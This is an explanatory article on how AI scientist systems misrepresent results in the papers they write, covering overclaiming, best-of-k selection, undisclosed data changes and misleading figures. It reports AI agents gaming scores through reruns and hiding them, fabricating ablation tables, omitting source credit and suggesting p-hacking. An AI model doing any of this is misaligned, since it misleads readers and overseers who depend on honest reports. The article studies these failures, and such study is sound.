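# Misleading figures and overclaimed conclusions in machine-generated research papers

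## How AI systems turn experiments into papers

An AI scientist system is software built on language models that carries a study from idea to finished paper with little or no human help. The best-known ones work in machine learning, because experiments there are programs that the system can write and run without a laboratory. The resulting paper has the usual abstract, plots, tables and conclusion, but it may misrepresent the experiments. A plot can leave out the runs that went badly, an abstract can overstate the results in the tables, and the text can describe a failed experiment as a partial success. Human researchers do all of this too, but in an AI scientist system a program makes most of these choices, under prompts that anyone can read if the developers publish them.

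The AI Scientist is a convenient example because its developers, at the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, published its prompts and sample papers along with their own criticism. Version 1, presented in *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), starts from experiment code that people wrote, while version 2, presented in *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), writes its own. The language models behind both date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well make fewer mistakes, but the design of the pipeline determines where choices about presentation arise.

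### Baselines, seeds and artifacts

A typical machine-learning paper proposes a change to a method and tests whether it helps. The researchers train the new method and an existing one, the baseline, and score both on the same data, often by accuracy, the share of examples a model gets right. Scores vary between runs because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, and the same code with another seed will usually give a slightly different score. Careful researchers therefore train each method with several seeds and report the mean and the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. An experiment that shows no effect, or none distinguishable from this variation, has a null result.

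Along with the paper, a system produces code, logs and result files that an outsider could use to check it, but these are often incomplete. In the survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found that 83% of 24 runnable systems release code, but only 38% release the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Without traces, an outsider can see from the code what the system could have run, but not which runs took place or how many were left out of the paper.

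### One paper from idea to review

Lu and colleagues walk through a paper on "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", which version 1 produced with the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5. Version 1 started from a template, a short program that trains small diffusion models (models that learn to generate data by removing noise step by step) on four toy datasets of points in the plane, shaped like a circle, a line, two moons and a dinosaur.

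The language model received this template and the instruction to act as an "ambitious AI PhD student who is looking to publish a paper". It proposed splitting the network into a branch for global structure and a branch for local detail, with a learned weighting between them. It also supplied a title and rated its idea 9 out of 10 for interest and 8 for novelty, which the team considers inflated. The model thus made its first choices about presentation, a title and an explanation of why the method should work, before any experiment had run.

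A coding assistant, Aider, then edited the template and ran up to five experiments, and it could use the results of each to plan the next. The prompt included the baseline's scores and a note that the model did not need to run the baseline again. The team had tuned the template slightly beforehand, but only the new method got further attempts inside the loop. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on both versions, includes the template code. The code trains one network per dataset, so each score in the dual-scale paper seems to rest on a single run.

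The system then plotted the results with a script that shows only the runs on a list of labels. The model is told to include "all relevant runs" and decides which those are. It is also told to write a file of notes describing each plot, which the later write-up depends on. Version 1 could not process images, so it wrote those descriptions without seeing the plots. In this case the system included every run, and the finished paper shows the intermediate experiments, one of them still labeled "Run 2". Lu and colleagues count this among the paper's defects, since papers do not normally show intermediate results. But including them makes the paper more useful to a reader who wants to know how many attempts came before the winning one.

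The model then filled in a paper template section by section, using the notes and plots, under an instruction to use only real results. Lu and colleagues found that the numbers in the main table matched the logs, but the text contained errors. The paper measures quality by KL divergence, an estimate of how far the distribution of generated points lies from the true one, so lower is better. For the dinosaur data, the text correctly reports a "12.8% reduction (from 0.989 to 0.862)". For the moons data, it reports a "3.3% improvement (from 0.090 to 0.093)", which is a deterioration. The paper also names V100 graphics processors as the hardware, although the model had no way of knowing what the team had used, which was H100s. In a last pass, the model edited the draft to cut repetition and streamline the argument.

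Finally, an automated reviewer, a language model that reads a paper and returns a review with scores, assessed the result. It worked from the extracted text alone and had no access to the figures. It gave the paper an overall score of 5 and recommended rejection, citing thin theory, heavy computing requirements and simple datasets. The review does not mention the moons sentence. Other studies have tested whether such reviewers reward overclaiming. The full design can add these scores to the archive of ideas from which later papers start, but the team skipped that step to generate papers in parallel.

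### What version 2 changed

Version 2 drops the human template and organizes many experiments as a tree, where each node holds a script, its scores and its plots. The search runs through four stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove or vary parts of a method to see what each contributes. A language model decides which node to continue based on the quality of the plots as well as the scores and the course of training, so a result's appearance affects whether the search builds on it.

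According to the supplement of the 2026 paper, the system moves from tuning to the main experiments once its code beats the baseline on metrics that a language model chose right after the idea stage. The paper's methods section gives a different trigger, stable training on at least two datasets. Fixing the metrics early makes it harder to pick a favorable one afterwards. But if the supplement is right, the main experiments start from code that already beats the baseline.

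At the end of each stage, the system reruns the best experiments with different seeds, and separate nodes compute means and standard deviations for the figures. This improves on version 1's diffusion template. The reruns can show that an experiment came out best by chance, but they don't show readers how many alternatives did worse.

Version 2 also uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to inspect the plots. It rejects plots with missing legends or misleading displays, and during drafting it compares each figure with its caption and the passages that mention it. The prompt for that comparison contains the abstract, the caption and the text, but not the underlying data. Some mismatches got through. In one finished paper, the caption refers to several settings for dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but the plot shows only the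 best setting.

Before drafting begins, a language model also condenses the experiment journal into a summary, and a result left out of that summary is unlikely to reach the paper. The prompt for plots calls for figures that "highlight main findings", but the prompt for the text, which the team wrote for a workshop on negative results, requires accuracy and counts negative findings as valid contributions. The best-known paper from version 2, which was written with that text prompt, openly reports that its method failed. A prompt written for a conference that favors improvements might have produced a different paper.

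Yamada and colleagues themselves picked three of about forty generated ideas, ran the whole pipeline several times for each, and submitted the best manuscript per idea. Reviewers gave one of the three an average score of 6.33, enough for acceptance at the workshop, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Readers of that paper do not see the other manuscripts generated from the same idea. The team stresses that nobody edited a manuscript and compares the procedure to a professor deciding which student's work is ready. They also concede that the study does not show how often the system succeeds.

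### Five ways to misreport one result

In an invented example, a system trains a new image classifier and a baseline with one seed each. The classifier reaches 90.9% accuracy and the baseline 90.1%. A fair description would give both numbers, mention the single seed and leave open whether the gap is due to chance. The table gives five faulty descriptions of this result to distinguish kinds of misreporting.

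| Kind | Definition | Wording in the paper | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overclaim | A statement stronger, broader or more certain than the study's own results support | "Our method reliably outperforms existing classifiers." | One seed, one baseline, one dataset |
| Spin | Wording that makes a null or unfavourable result read as a favourable one | "The gain points to the method's great promise." | Nobody can tell the gap from noise |
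| Selective reporting, or cherry-picking | Choosing which runs, datasets or analyses to report after seeing their results | "Our method scores 90.9%, the baseline 90.1%." | The baseline won on three other datasets, which the paper omits |
| Fabrication | Reporting a result that no run produced | "90.9 ± 0.2 over five seeds" | Only one seed ran |
| Misattribution | Reporting a number that a run did produce, but for the wrong experiment, metric or run | "90.9% on the test set" | 90.9% is the score on the data that served for tuning |

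One run of each method doesn't show how much the scores vary between runs. If four more baseline runs with different seeds scored 89.4, 90.2, 90.6 and 91.0, then the five baseline runs, including the original 90.1, would have a mean of about 90.3 and a standard deviation of about 0.6, and one of them would beat the new method. If the new method varied just as much and had no real effect, the difference between one run of each would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 × √2, or 0.85. Assuming a normal distribution, the new method would then come out at least 0.8 points ahead about one time in six.

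These categories overlap. Lu and colleagues describe the moons sentence as positive spin, but it is also an overclaim, because "improvement" is plainly false there. Selective reporting can occur without any false sentences. Misattribution is hard to catch because the number does appear in the logs, so a search for "90.9" will find it.

Version 1 fabricated some results, partly because an early writing prompt required confidence intervals and ablation studies in every paper. When no run had supplied them, the system sometimes invented an entire ablation table. The team reports that it solved this by telling the model to include only results it had directly observed. None of the five definitions depends on intent, so a reader can apply them by comparing the paper with the runs.

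### When every number is correct

Suppose a paper reports that its new method "outperforms" the baseline "on image classification", with 90.9% accuracy against 90.1%, and "cuts errors by 8%". If both accuracies are right, the 8% is right too, because the error rate falls from 9.9% to 9.1%. A program that compared the paper with the logs would find nothing wrong. The paper still overclaims, because "outperforms" implies that a rerun would give the same order, and "on image classification" implies that a result from one dataset holds for image classification in general.

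Claims about causes are even harder to check this way. The dual-scale paper attributes its gains to separate handling of global and local features. Lu and colleagues found that the layer meant to enlarge the local branch's input expands two coordinates to four, but the code then uses only the first two, so the input is not enlarged. They suspect that the network works more like a mixture of experts, in which parts of a network specialise, and say the paper's account needs more rigorous investigation. The scores did improve on some datasets, but the table of scores does not test the paper's explanation.

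Most readers have only the paper to go on, and they cannot check the seeds or traces for most of the systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed. They see the abstract first, because that is what literature databases return, and then the figures, which summarize many runs in a form that nobody can recompute by eye. Version 1's novelty check also relied on the abstracts of the top ten search results, so an inflated abstract can mislead an AI system as easily as a person.

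The accepted workshop paper tests whether a network can generalise to new arithmetic expressions, and describes its test set as 200 expressions "not seen during training". When Yamada and colleagues ran the data-generating code ten times, on average about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set. A reader could not have detected this overlap from the paper alone, and neither of the two reviews that the team had permission to print mentions it.

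## Reporting the best run

In the invented example above, each method ran once, and a classifier no better than its baseline scored at least 0.8 points higher about one time in six. But an AI scientist system can easily rerun its own method. If it runs that classifier 20 times and reports only the highest score, the chance of a lead that large rises to about two in three, and every number in the paper still matches the logs.

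### How selection turns noise into a gain

Suppose a new method has no effect at all, so its scores scatter around the same mean as the baseline's, in a normal distribution. The highest of k independent scores lies below a value x only if all k of them do. If Φ(x) is the probability that one score lies below x, measured in standard deviations from the mean, then all k lie below it with probability Φ(x)^k. The derivative of that expression is the density of the highest score, k · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(k−1), where φ is the normal density. Averaging x over this density gives the expected highest score:

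E(k) = ∫ x · k · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

If scores are normally distributed, the best of 5 runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, rising to 1.54 for 10 runs and 1.87 for 20. Even 100 runs give only about 2.5, so a handful of reruns produces much of the effect. Version 1 of The AI Scientist allows up to five experiments per idea. The code changes between experiments, but even if none of the changes had any effect, the best of five would on average score more than one standard deviation above the mean.

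Suppose scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and a system runs the useless method 20 times on a dataset and the baseline once. On average, the best of the 20 runs beats the baseline by 1.87 × 0.5, or about 0.93 points. To satisfy a sceptical reader, the system repeats the procedure on ten datasets. The best of 20 runs has a standard deviation of about 0.26 points and the single baseline run has one of 0.5, so the gap between them has a standard deviation of √(0.26² + 0.5²), or about 0.56. The average gap over ten datasets then has a standard error of 0.56 / √10, or about 0.18. The average gain of 0.93 points is about five standard errors above zero, which most readers would take as overwhelming evidence that the method works.

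Averaging over datasets shrinks the noise but not the bias, because the system picked the luckiest run on every dataset. Forty datasets would halve the standard error but leave the gain at 0.93 points, about ten standard errors from zero. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of runs. Its last column relies on the baseline winning one time in k + 1, since its single run is as likely as any other to score highest.

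| Runs of the useless method per dataset | Expected best score (standard deviations above the mean) | Apparent gain (points) | Average gain over ten datasets (standard errors from zero) | Chance of beating the baseline on all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 | 3.1 | 16% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 4.2 | 39% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.93 | 5.2 | 61% |

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, compare reporting only the best run to fishing dozens of times and showing only the largest catch. They measure evidence by a likelihood ratio, the probability of a convincing result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. In their example, a true claim yields a convincing result 90% of the time and a false one 2% of the time, a ratio of 45. The chance that a false claim yields at least one convincing result in m independent attempts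 is 1 − (1 − 0.02)^m. For 20 attempts that is 33%, and the ratio drops to about 3. Reruns with fresh seeds each count as a full attempt because their random variation is independent, but 20 analyses that largely repeat one another count as fewer than 20.

The simplest remedy is to give the baseline as many runs as the new method, or to report the mean of all runs for both. A system can also rerun the winner with new seeds and report only the reruns, since the luck that helped it win does not carry over. Version 2 of The AI Scientist reruns the winner at the end of each stage, which helps as long as the paper leaves out the original winning score.

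Machine-learning researchers also guard against this by dividing their data into a training set, a validation set for making choices, and a test set that they use once for the final score. If a system picks the best of 20 runs by validation score, the test score benefits only to the extent that the two scores are correlated across runs. With a correlation of 0.5 and equal spread, the expected gain on the test set is half of 0.93 points. Even that gain comes from one lucky network, and 20 runs of the baseline would have produced an equally lucky one.

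### What two systems selected under controlled conditions

This safeguard fails if the part of the system that chooses among experiments has access to the test scores. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) checked for this in version 2 of The AI Scientist and in Agent Laboratory, which takes a person's research idea through experiments to a written report. The researchers invented a task to keep the language models from drawing on memorised answers. Each example is a sequence of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red", determines whether it is accepted or rejected. Because the researchers wrote the rules and generated the data, they knew how hard each dataset was and the best possible score.

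For the selection experiment, the team had the systems carry out full projects and picked five candidate results from the logs of each project. The candidates ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. The team then made a second set in which it reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. It gave both sets to the system's reward function, which scores research attempts and decides which one goes into the paper. A function that ignores test scores would choose the same candidate from both sets.

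Both systems' reward functions could see the test results, and both systematically favoured candidates with strong test scores even when the training and validation scores were weak. The validation set therefore offers no protection in either system, and the score reported in the paper can include all of the best run's luck. The experiment does not measure how many points finished papers gain this way, which depends on how many candidates a project produces and how widely their scores vary.

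A separate experiment tested for cruder cheating, in which a system trains on test data. The team flipped 20% or 30% of the labels without telling the systems. Even a model that has learned the true rule perfectly disagrees with every flipped label, so its accuracy cannot reliably exceed 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would mean that the system had trained on test data. Luo and colleagues found that neither system had done so, but that the systems had changed the data in other ways. In one Agent Laboratory run, accuracy was 71.0%, slightly over the 70% limit, and the code showed that the system had used only part of the benchmark. In another run, it had created a synthetic dataset, according to the logs to speed up training or prototyping. Neither paper disclosed the change to the data.

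Version 2 of The AI Scientist did the same in five runs, although the prompt included a script for loading the full data. Its papers sometimes didn't mention the substitution. Luo and colleagues suspect that the system's internal feedback favours quick solutions that score well and does little to enforce the intended procedure.

Subsampling the test set also inflates the best run's score. At a true accuracy of 70%, sampling error gives scores a standard deviation of about 0.46 points on 10,000 test examples and about 2 points on 500. If each of 20 runs drew its own 500 examples, the best would beat the average by almost 4 points through sampling error alone. A system that cuts the test set to save time and then keeps its highest score can therefore report a large gain without any step that looks like cheating.

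The other two experiments had more mixed results. In one, the systems had to choose 4 of 20 datasets, listed in random order under meaningless five-letter names. Each dataset came with a score to beat, which was higher for easier datasets. Agent Laboratory used the first four on the list, whatever their difficulty, in 82.4% of the 945 runs that chose a dataset. Version 2 of The AI Scientist leaned towards easy datasets. Of the choices in its written research ideas, 47.1% were in the easiest of five tiers, compared with 18.0% when the prompt didn't include the scores to beat.

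This can give readers an inflated impression, since they see high accuracies on datasets they know nothing about. But both systems made these choices before running any experiment, so this is not selective reporting in the sense of choosing after seeing the results. For the same reason, the experiment could not have detected a system that dropped a dataset because its method did badly there.

For the last experiment, Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable accuracy measures, one giving more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to sequences with many different colours. They then corrupted the test labels so that the two measures disagreed. In a trial with a simple baseline, one corruption left the colour measure at 71.5% and the shape measure at 68.0%. A system that cherry-picked results would report only the higher score, but they found no evidence that either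 system did this. However, the choice of metric was arbitrary and depended on the order in which the prompt listed the measures. The systems also sometimes replaced the requested measures with others.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a language model could tell afterwards if a project contained a given fault. From the finished paper alone, it was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time.

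### InnovationEval

The same practice has turned up in finished write-ups from much newer models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, built InnovationEval to test whether a model can invent a machine-learning technique unaided. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), the institute's report on the first results, answers no. According to a summary with the same title (Owen and Bye, 2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Their task was to develop a new method for training a language model further after its initial training, and to beat a strong baseline with it. For comparison, Epoch used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a human-invented technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

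When progress stalled, both models reran near-identical training runs, which let random variation lift the score of a method that did little. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), a study of agent-written papers, adds that the agents submitted the best result for each dataset, as in the worked example above. Transcripts show that both models recognised that this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved states of the network during training). Yet its write-up mentions the reruns only in passing, and only for some metrics, and Sol's does not mention them.

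Little of the claimed improvement remained once Epoch excluded the gains from reruns. Fable 5's technique had not improved performance. Sol's method reached 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At similar training time, and counting only the part that the task allowed, it reached 15%. The drop from 35% to 15% reflects the slower training as well as the selection of the best run, so it does not show how much the reruns alone contributed. The remaining 15% also seems to come from earlier methods that Sol had access to.

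The write-ups were misleading in other ways. They described in detail mechanisms that contributed little, and they barely acknowledged the existing work that, according to the models' reasoning, the methods were based on. Epoch later ran the task with GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO. It searched the starting code for that name but did not mention SDPO as its source.

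Owen and Bye think the reruns were probably reward hacking, meaning that a system raises its score without doing what the task intends. They leave open how much was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion or incoherent behaviour. Either way, the write-up misleads readers. The evidence covers only one task and a few models, so it cannot show how common the practice is, but it is unusually direct because the transcripts record both the reruns and the reason for them. In most cases, outsiders can only suspect that results were selected. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, one human reviewer thought an agent's results were "clearly a result of post hoc choices".

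### What an automated inspector can catch

For *ResearchGym*, a benchmark for AI research agents, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five papers that had won oral or spotlight slots or similar honours at machine-learning and language-processing conferences in 2025. They removed each paper's own method from its code and asked agents to beat the remaining baselines. An agent running on GPT-5 attempted each task three times. It beat the baselines in only one of the 15 runs, and in that run it also outperformed the paper's own method. A developer who published only that run could truthfully claim that an AI agent had beaten award-winning research.

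Garikaparthi and colleagues report both the mean and the best of three runs for each task, and present the best as the agent's ceiling. By chance alone, the best of three lies about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Reporting it is not misleading here, because its label gives the number of runs and the mean appears next to it.

After each run, an inspection agent checks the logs, code version history and file changes for signs that the research agent has gamed the evaluation, such as unauthorised edits to the grading code or suspiciously perfect scores. The team tested the inspection agent by planting known kinds of cheating and refining its prompts. These tests show that it can recognise tricks its designers thought of, but they don't measure how often it misses others.

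Best-of-k selection could well be easy to miss. An agent can rerun an unchanged training script and keep the best score without editing grading code, leaking test data or hard-coding a result. Even if the log records every rerun, an inspector has to count them and compare the count with what the agent reports. ResearchGym's design also allows this, because agents can call the grading script during a run and see scores before they decide what to submit.

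### Evidence that agents do not always search for good results

Agents can also use repeated runs to find out how much luck matters. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents try to train a small language model to a fixed level of error in as few steps as possible. The public leaderboard credits the baseline with 3,250 steps, but it needed 3,290 under the company's own verification rule, and the agents had to start from the higher figure. In 62 of roughly 100 runs, the models first wrote scripts to measure the noise instead of relying on the official estimate. In 42 of these, they found that results varied even when the seed stayed the same. Runs that began by measuring the noise were concentrated at the top of the ranking, which suggests that doing so helps a system make real progress. It does not guarantee honest reporting, since Fable 5 and Sol also understood the noise and used it to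 raise their scores.

Pressure from users can also lead an agent to p-hack, that is, to keep trying analyses until one reaches statistical significance. Coding agents sometimes refuse to do this, but a study cited in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) found that reframing the request gets around the refusal. Daley and colleagues built an agent at Meta that helps staff analyse A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly chosen users. Ordinary code computes every figure in the agent's results, so the language model has little chance to invent one. In a number of sessions, though, the agent recommended p-hacking techniques, such as removing readings from unfavourable days, to experimenters who wanted a positive result. Some had asked for this outright, for instance by asking whether the effect was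 significant in any seven-day period.

A four-week test contains 22 such periods. They overlap, so they amount to fewer than 22 independent attempts. The agent can search them in seconds, which would once have taken an analyst hours. Meta now audits completed sessions for searches of this kind, for exclusions added after seeing the data, and for tests extended after looking at the results. Experimenters can still explore freely, but they should base product launch decisions on the metrics and duration they fixed beforehand. Even if an AI scientist system has no eager experimenter behind it, a prompt or reward function that favours improvements can have the same effect.

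The most encouraging evidence comes from 936 studies that AI agents wrote over 12 weeks in 2026 on alphaXiv, a platform for discussing preprints. People chose the broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses and analyses. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that the agents formed communities in which it was common to retract mistaken claims publicly before publication and to acknowledge negative findings as often as positive ones. One agent immediately posted an "important correction" to its own headline result. In a blind comparison of 202 of the studies with similar human preprints, two AI judges scored how well the claims matched the evidence, giving the agents' papers an average of 9.32 out of 10 and the human ones 7.23, according to a Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество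 с собственным журналом* (2026).

That score is based on the evidence a paper presents, so a paper that reports the best of 20 runs can match its own table perfectly. In the experiment, agents also frequently overstated null findings and overlooked errors in experimental code when evaluation relied on the manuscript text alone. In the final week, one laboratory started a journal with agents as authors, editors and reviewers. Its reviewers reran the experiments on the original data and caught flaws that text-only AI review had missed.

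## Figures that misrepresent the results

A plot can mislead even if the system reports every run and copies every number correctly. In an AI scientist system, a short plotting script sets where the axis starts, how much a curve is smoothed and what the legend calls each line. The text may then describe a pattern that the plot does not show, or refer to a figure that is missing from the paper.

Direct evidence on these failures in AI-written papers is limited. Most of it comes from developers who inspected a few of their own systems' papers and reported examples rather than rates. Researchers have tested much more thoroughly how language models draw and read charts, but with official statistics, dashboards and charts from social media. Those tests can show which mistakes a model tends to make, but not how often those mistakes reach a finished research paper.

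### The lie factor

Edward Tufte, an American statistician, proposed a measure of distortion in his book *The Visual Display of Quantitative Information* (1983). His lie factor is the size of an effect in the graphic divided by its size in the data, where the size of an effect means the relative change from the first value to the second:

lie factor = (change in drawn size ÷ first drawn size) / (change in value ÷ first value)

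An accurate chart has a lie factor of 1. Tufte considered anything above 1.05 or below 0.95 a substantial distortion. One of his examples, a newspaper chart of fuel-economy standards, had a lie factor of 14.8.

In the invented example from the first section, the baseline scores 90.1% and the new classifier 90.9%. The relative change in the data is 0.8 / 90.1, or about 0.89%. If a bar chart starts its vertical axis at 90, the baseline's bar is 0.1 units high and the classifier's is 0.9, nine times as tall. The relative change in the graphic is (0.9 − 0.1) / 0.1, or 800%. Dividing 800% by 0.89% gives a lie factor of about 900.

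For a baseline score a and an axis that starts at c, the lie factor simplifies to a / (a − c) because the new method's score cancels out. The table shows how quickly the lie factor grows as c approaches a.

| Axis starts at | Classifier's bar ÷ baseline's bar | Lie factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 2.2 |
| 80 | 1.08 | 8.9 |
| 89 | 1.73 | 82 |
| 90 | 9 | 901 |

Matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library, starts ordinary bar charts at zero unless the script sets another range. It fits the axis of a line chart to the data, so that axis is usually truncated by default.

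### When an axis can start above zero

A bar represents a value by its length, so if the axis starts at 90 instead of 0, the bar's length no longer represents the value. Dots and lines represent values by their position, which readers compare with other positions and with the tick labels. A truncated axis is therefore acceptable in a dot or line plot, as long as the tick labels are legible and the methods share one axis.

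An axis that doesn't start at zero is often the better choice for a dot plot. In a plot 10 centimetres tall with an axis from 0 to 100, the gap of 0.8 points takes up less than a millimetre. A dot plot from 89 to 92 can show the classifier's single run and all five baseline runs from the earlier example, and a reader would see that one baseline run, at 91.0, beat the classifier. The bar chart that starts at 90 cannot show the weakest baseline run, which scored 89.4.

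Zero is also not always a natural starting point for an axis. On a test with two equally common classes, guessing gets about 50% accuracy. Loss, the quantity that training minimises, can fall by several orders of magnitude. A logarithmic axis suits that range but has no zero.

An axis can also be too wide. If a new method loses two points of accuracy, a line chart from 0 to 100 makes the loss hard to see, and a claim of "comparable performance" will look right. The choice of quantity also matters. The same two results plotted as error rates are 9.9% and 9.1%, a visible drop of 8%, while the accuracies differ by less than 1%. Both charts can start at zero and have a lie factor of 1, so the lie factor gives no reason to prefer either.

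### Kinds of misleading chart

*Is this chart lying to me?* (Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues, 2025) introduces Misviz, a collection of 2,604 real charts for testing whether software can recognise misleading ones. About 70% of the charts are misleading, and the paper distinguishes 12 kinds of fault. The definitions in the table follow the paper's, and the examples are invented to show how each fault could look in a machine-learning paper.

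| Kind | What goes wrong | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | Drawn sizes do not match the value labels | A bar with the label 90.1 ends at 85 on the axis |
| 3D effects | Perspective distorts sizes | The bars in front look larger than those behind |
| Truncated axis | The axis does not start at zero | Accuracy bars start at 90 |
| Inappropriate axis range | The range is too broad or too narrow for the trend | One early spike in the loss flattens the rest of the curve |
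| Dual axis | Two parallel axes have different scales | The new method's loss uses the left axis, the baseline's the right |
| Inverted axis | The axis runs against convention | Error rates increase towards the bottom |
| Inconsistent tick intervals | Evenly spaced ticks have uneven values | Training steps 100, 200, 1,000 and 5,000 stand at equal distances |
| Inconsistent binning | Groups have unequal widths | Texts of 1–10, 11–20 and 21–500 words |
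| Discretised variable | The chart cuts a continuous quantity into categories | A heat map uses one colour above 90% and another below |
| Inappropriate order | Items appear in an unusual order | Epochs run 1, 10, 2, 3 |
| Inappropriate line chart | A line connects unrelated categories | A line joins the scores on five separate datasets |
| Inappropriate pie chart | The slices are not parts of a whole | Each slice is one method's accuracy |

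Misrepresentation is the most common fault in Misviz, at 32% of the charts, followed by 3D effects at 14% and truncated axes at 9%. These shares don't apply to research papers because many of the charts come from websites and forums that collect bad ones.

Tonglet and colleagues chose their 12 kinds of misleading chart from an existing list of 74. They left out kinds that are rare, that confuse rather than deceive, or that a layperson could not recognise. They also left out charts that follow every design rule and still mislead, for instance through incomplete data or a slanted title. Many of the most likely problems in a machine-learning paper are of this last type.

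### Error bars, smoothing and single seeds

Readers can't tell from a chart of two accuracies without error bars whether 0.8 points is a large gap. The five baseline runs have a standard deviation of about 0.6, so an error bar extending one standard deviation either side of their mean of 90.3 would reach the classifier's 90.9. An axis that starts at 90 would cut off the lower end of that error bar.

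A plot's caption needs to define its error bars. For the same five baseline runs, a script could draw bars of ±0.27 (the standard error of the mean), ±0.60 (the standard deviation) or ±0.74 (a 95% confidence interval). All three are standard, but a reader who mistakes the standard error for the spread between runs will think the baseline is far more consistent than it is.

Training curves are jagged, so researchers often smooth them by replacing each point with the average of its neighbours. Averaging 25 independent points cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a fifth, but neighbouring points in a real training curve are usually correlated, so the reduction is smaller. Smoothing does no harm if the caption gives the number of points averaged and the raw curve stays visible behind the smoothed one. It misleads if the paper praises the method for stable training, or if the script smooths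 one method's curve more than the other's.

A plot may also present a single seed as typical. With five seeds, a "representative" curve could come from the middle run or the best one. A paper can report the correct average in its table and still plot the best seed.

The published examples from AI-written papers, such as the leftover "Run 2" label and the caption about missing dropout settings, are milder labelling faults that a careful reader can notice without the data. Over-smoothing and a flattering choice of seed can't be detected from the image alone, so their absence from the published inspections is weak evidence that they are rare.

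### What chart-writing models draw

Suleymanli, Lageweg and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts*, asked eight language models to make 25 charts from Statistics Netherlands data. Each model received the column names, a sample row and a description of the data, and had one attempt to write the plotting code for each chart, without seeing the result. The researchers judged each attempt with 22 yes-or-no questions about its appearance, code and handling of the data.

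When Suleymanli and colleagues tested language models on making charts, the code usually worked, scoring between 7.77 and 8.97 out of 10. Scores were lower for appearance, from 5.55 for Gemma 2 to 7.50 for OpenAI's o1, and for handling the data, from 4.86 to 7.37. One common flaw was a vertical axis that did not start at zero and so exaggerated minor fluctuations. The researchers did not count how often this happened. Some requests were for time series, where a truncated axis can be fair, so counting misleading charts would require judging each one.

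The dataset stored time periods as text, which the plotting library treats as categories, so some charts had time axes out of order or unevenly spaced. Some models left gaps and outliers in the data untreated, which produced jagged or misleading trends. Others labeled axes with the dataset's internal codes.

One request was for a chart of the numbers of newborn boys and girls in each region of the Caribbean Netherlands. Llama 3.1 grouped the births by year instead and drew the girls' bars over the boys', which hid the boys' bars wherever they were shorter. GPT-4 also grouped by year and connected the values with lines, and Claude 3.5 averaged all the regions together. Only o1 drew the requested chart. The other three charts each met seven of the eight criteria for appearance, but Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 each met only three of the seven criteria for data, and Claude 3.5 met five, so a reader judging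 the charts by appearance would have missed most of their errors.

The results probably overstate the problem for an AI scientist system. These models are older, and they had to guess at columns in a dataset they couldn't open, whereas an AI scientist system usually plots files that its own code has just written. Some of the low data scores may also come from the separate search program that chose the datasets. Its first choice was the intended dataset for only 36% of the questions, though many of the others contained similar data.

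### Claims that a plot does not support

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how AI systems describe their own figures. The system it describes, built at the University of Tokyo on top of version 2 of The AI Scientist, starts from a published paper and its code and tries to improve the paper's method. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes the programs and the manuscript. It keeps changing the method, for up to 50 attempts, until the new version beats the original, so it normally has an improvement to report when it starts writing.

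The team generated 18 papers about improvements to three published methods, picked one good paper per method, and checked the unedited text against the code and results. Two of the methods recognise images that belong to none of the classes a model knows. The third estimates whether a language model saw a given text during its training. In two of the three papers, the team found plausible-sounding claims that the figures did not support.

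Miyai and colleagues noticed the same tendency throughout development. When a table showed the new method ahead, the writing agent gave plausible but groundless reasons for its success. When it described a figure, it exaggerated the method's effectiveness beyond what was visible in the figure.

In an invented example, two training curves overlap almost everywhere and the new method's curve ends slightly higher. The text describes the new method as one that "converges faster and more stably". This claim includes no number that a reader could check against a log, and it matches how people expect a successful method's curve to look. Many readers will glance at the plot, see one line end above the other, and read on.

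Errors in tables turned out to be easier to fix. A program now converts the ablation results directly into finished tables, and the team reports that this greatly reduced copying errors. Statements about the shape of a curve can't be filled in this way unless someone first decides how to measure the shape, because there is no stored result to copy.

The system revises each draft in three rounds, and in each round the writing agent looks for mismatches between the text and the results. A model that reads images also comments on whether the figures, captions and abstract fit together. These checks did not remove the unsupported claims. One reason could be that the model interprets the figures alongside an abstract that already claims success.

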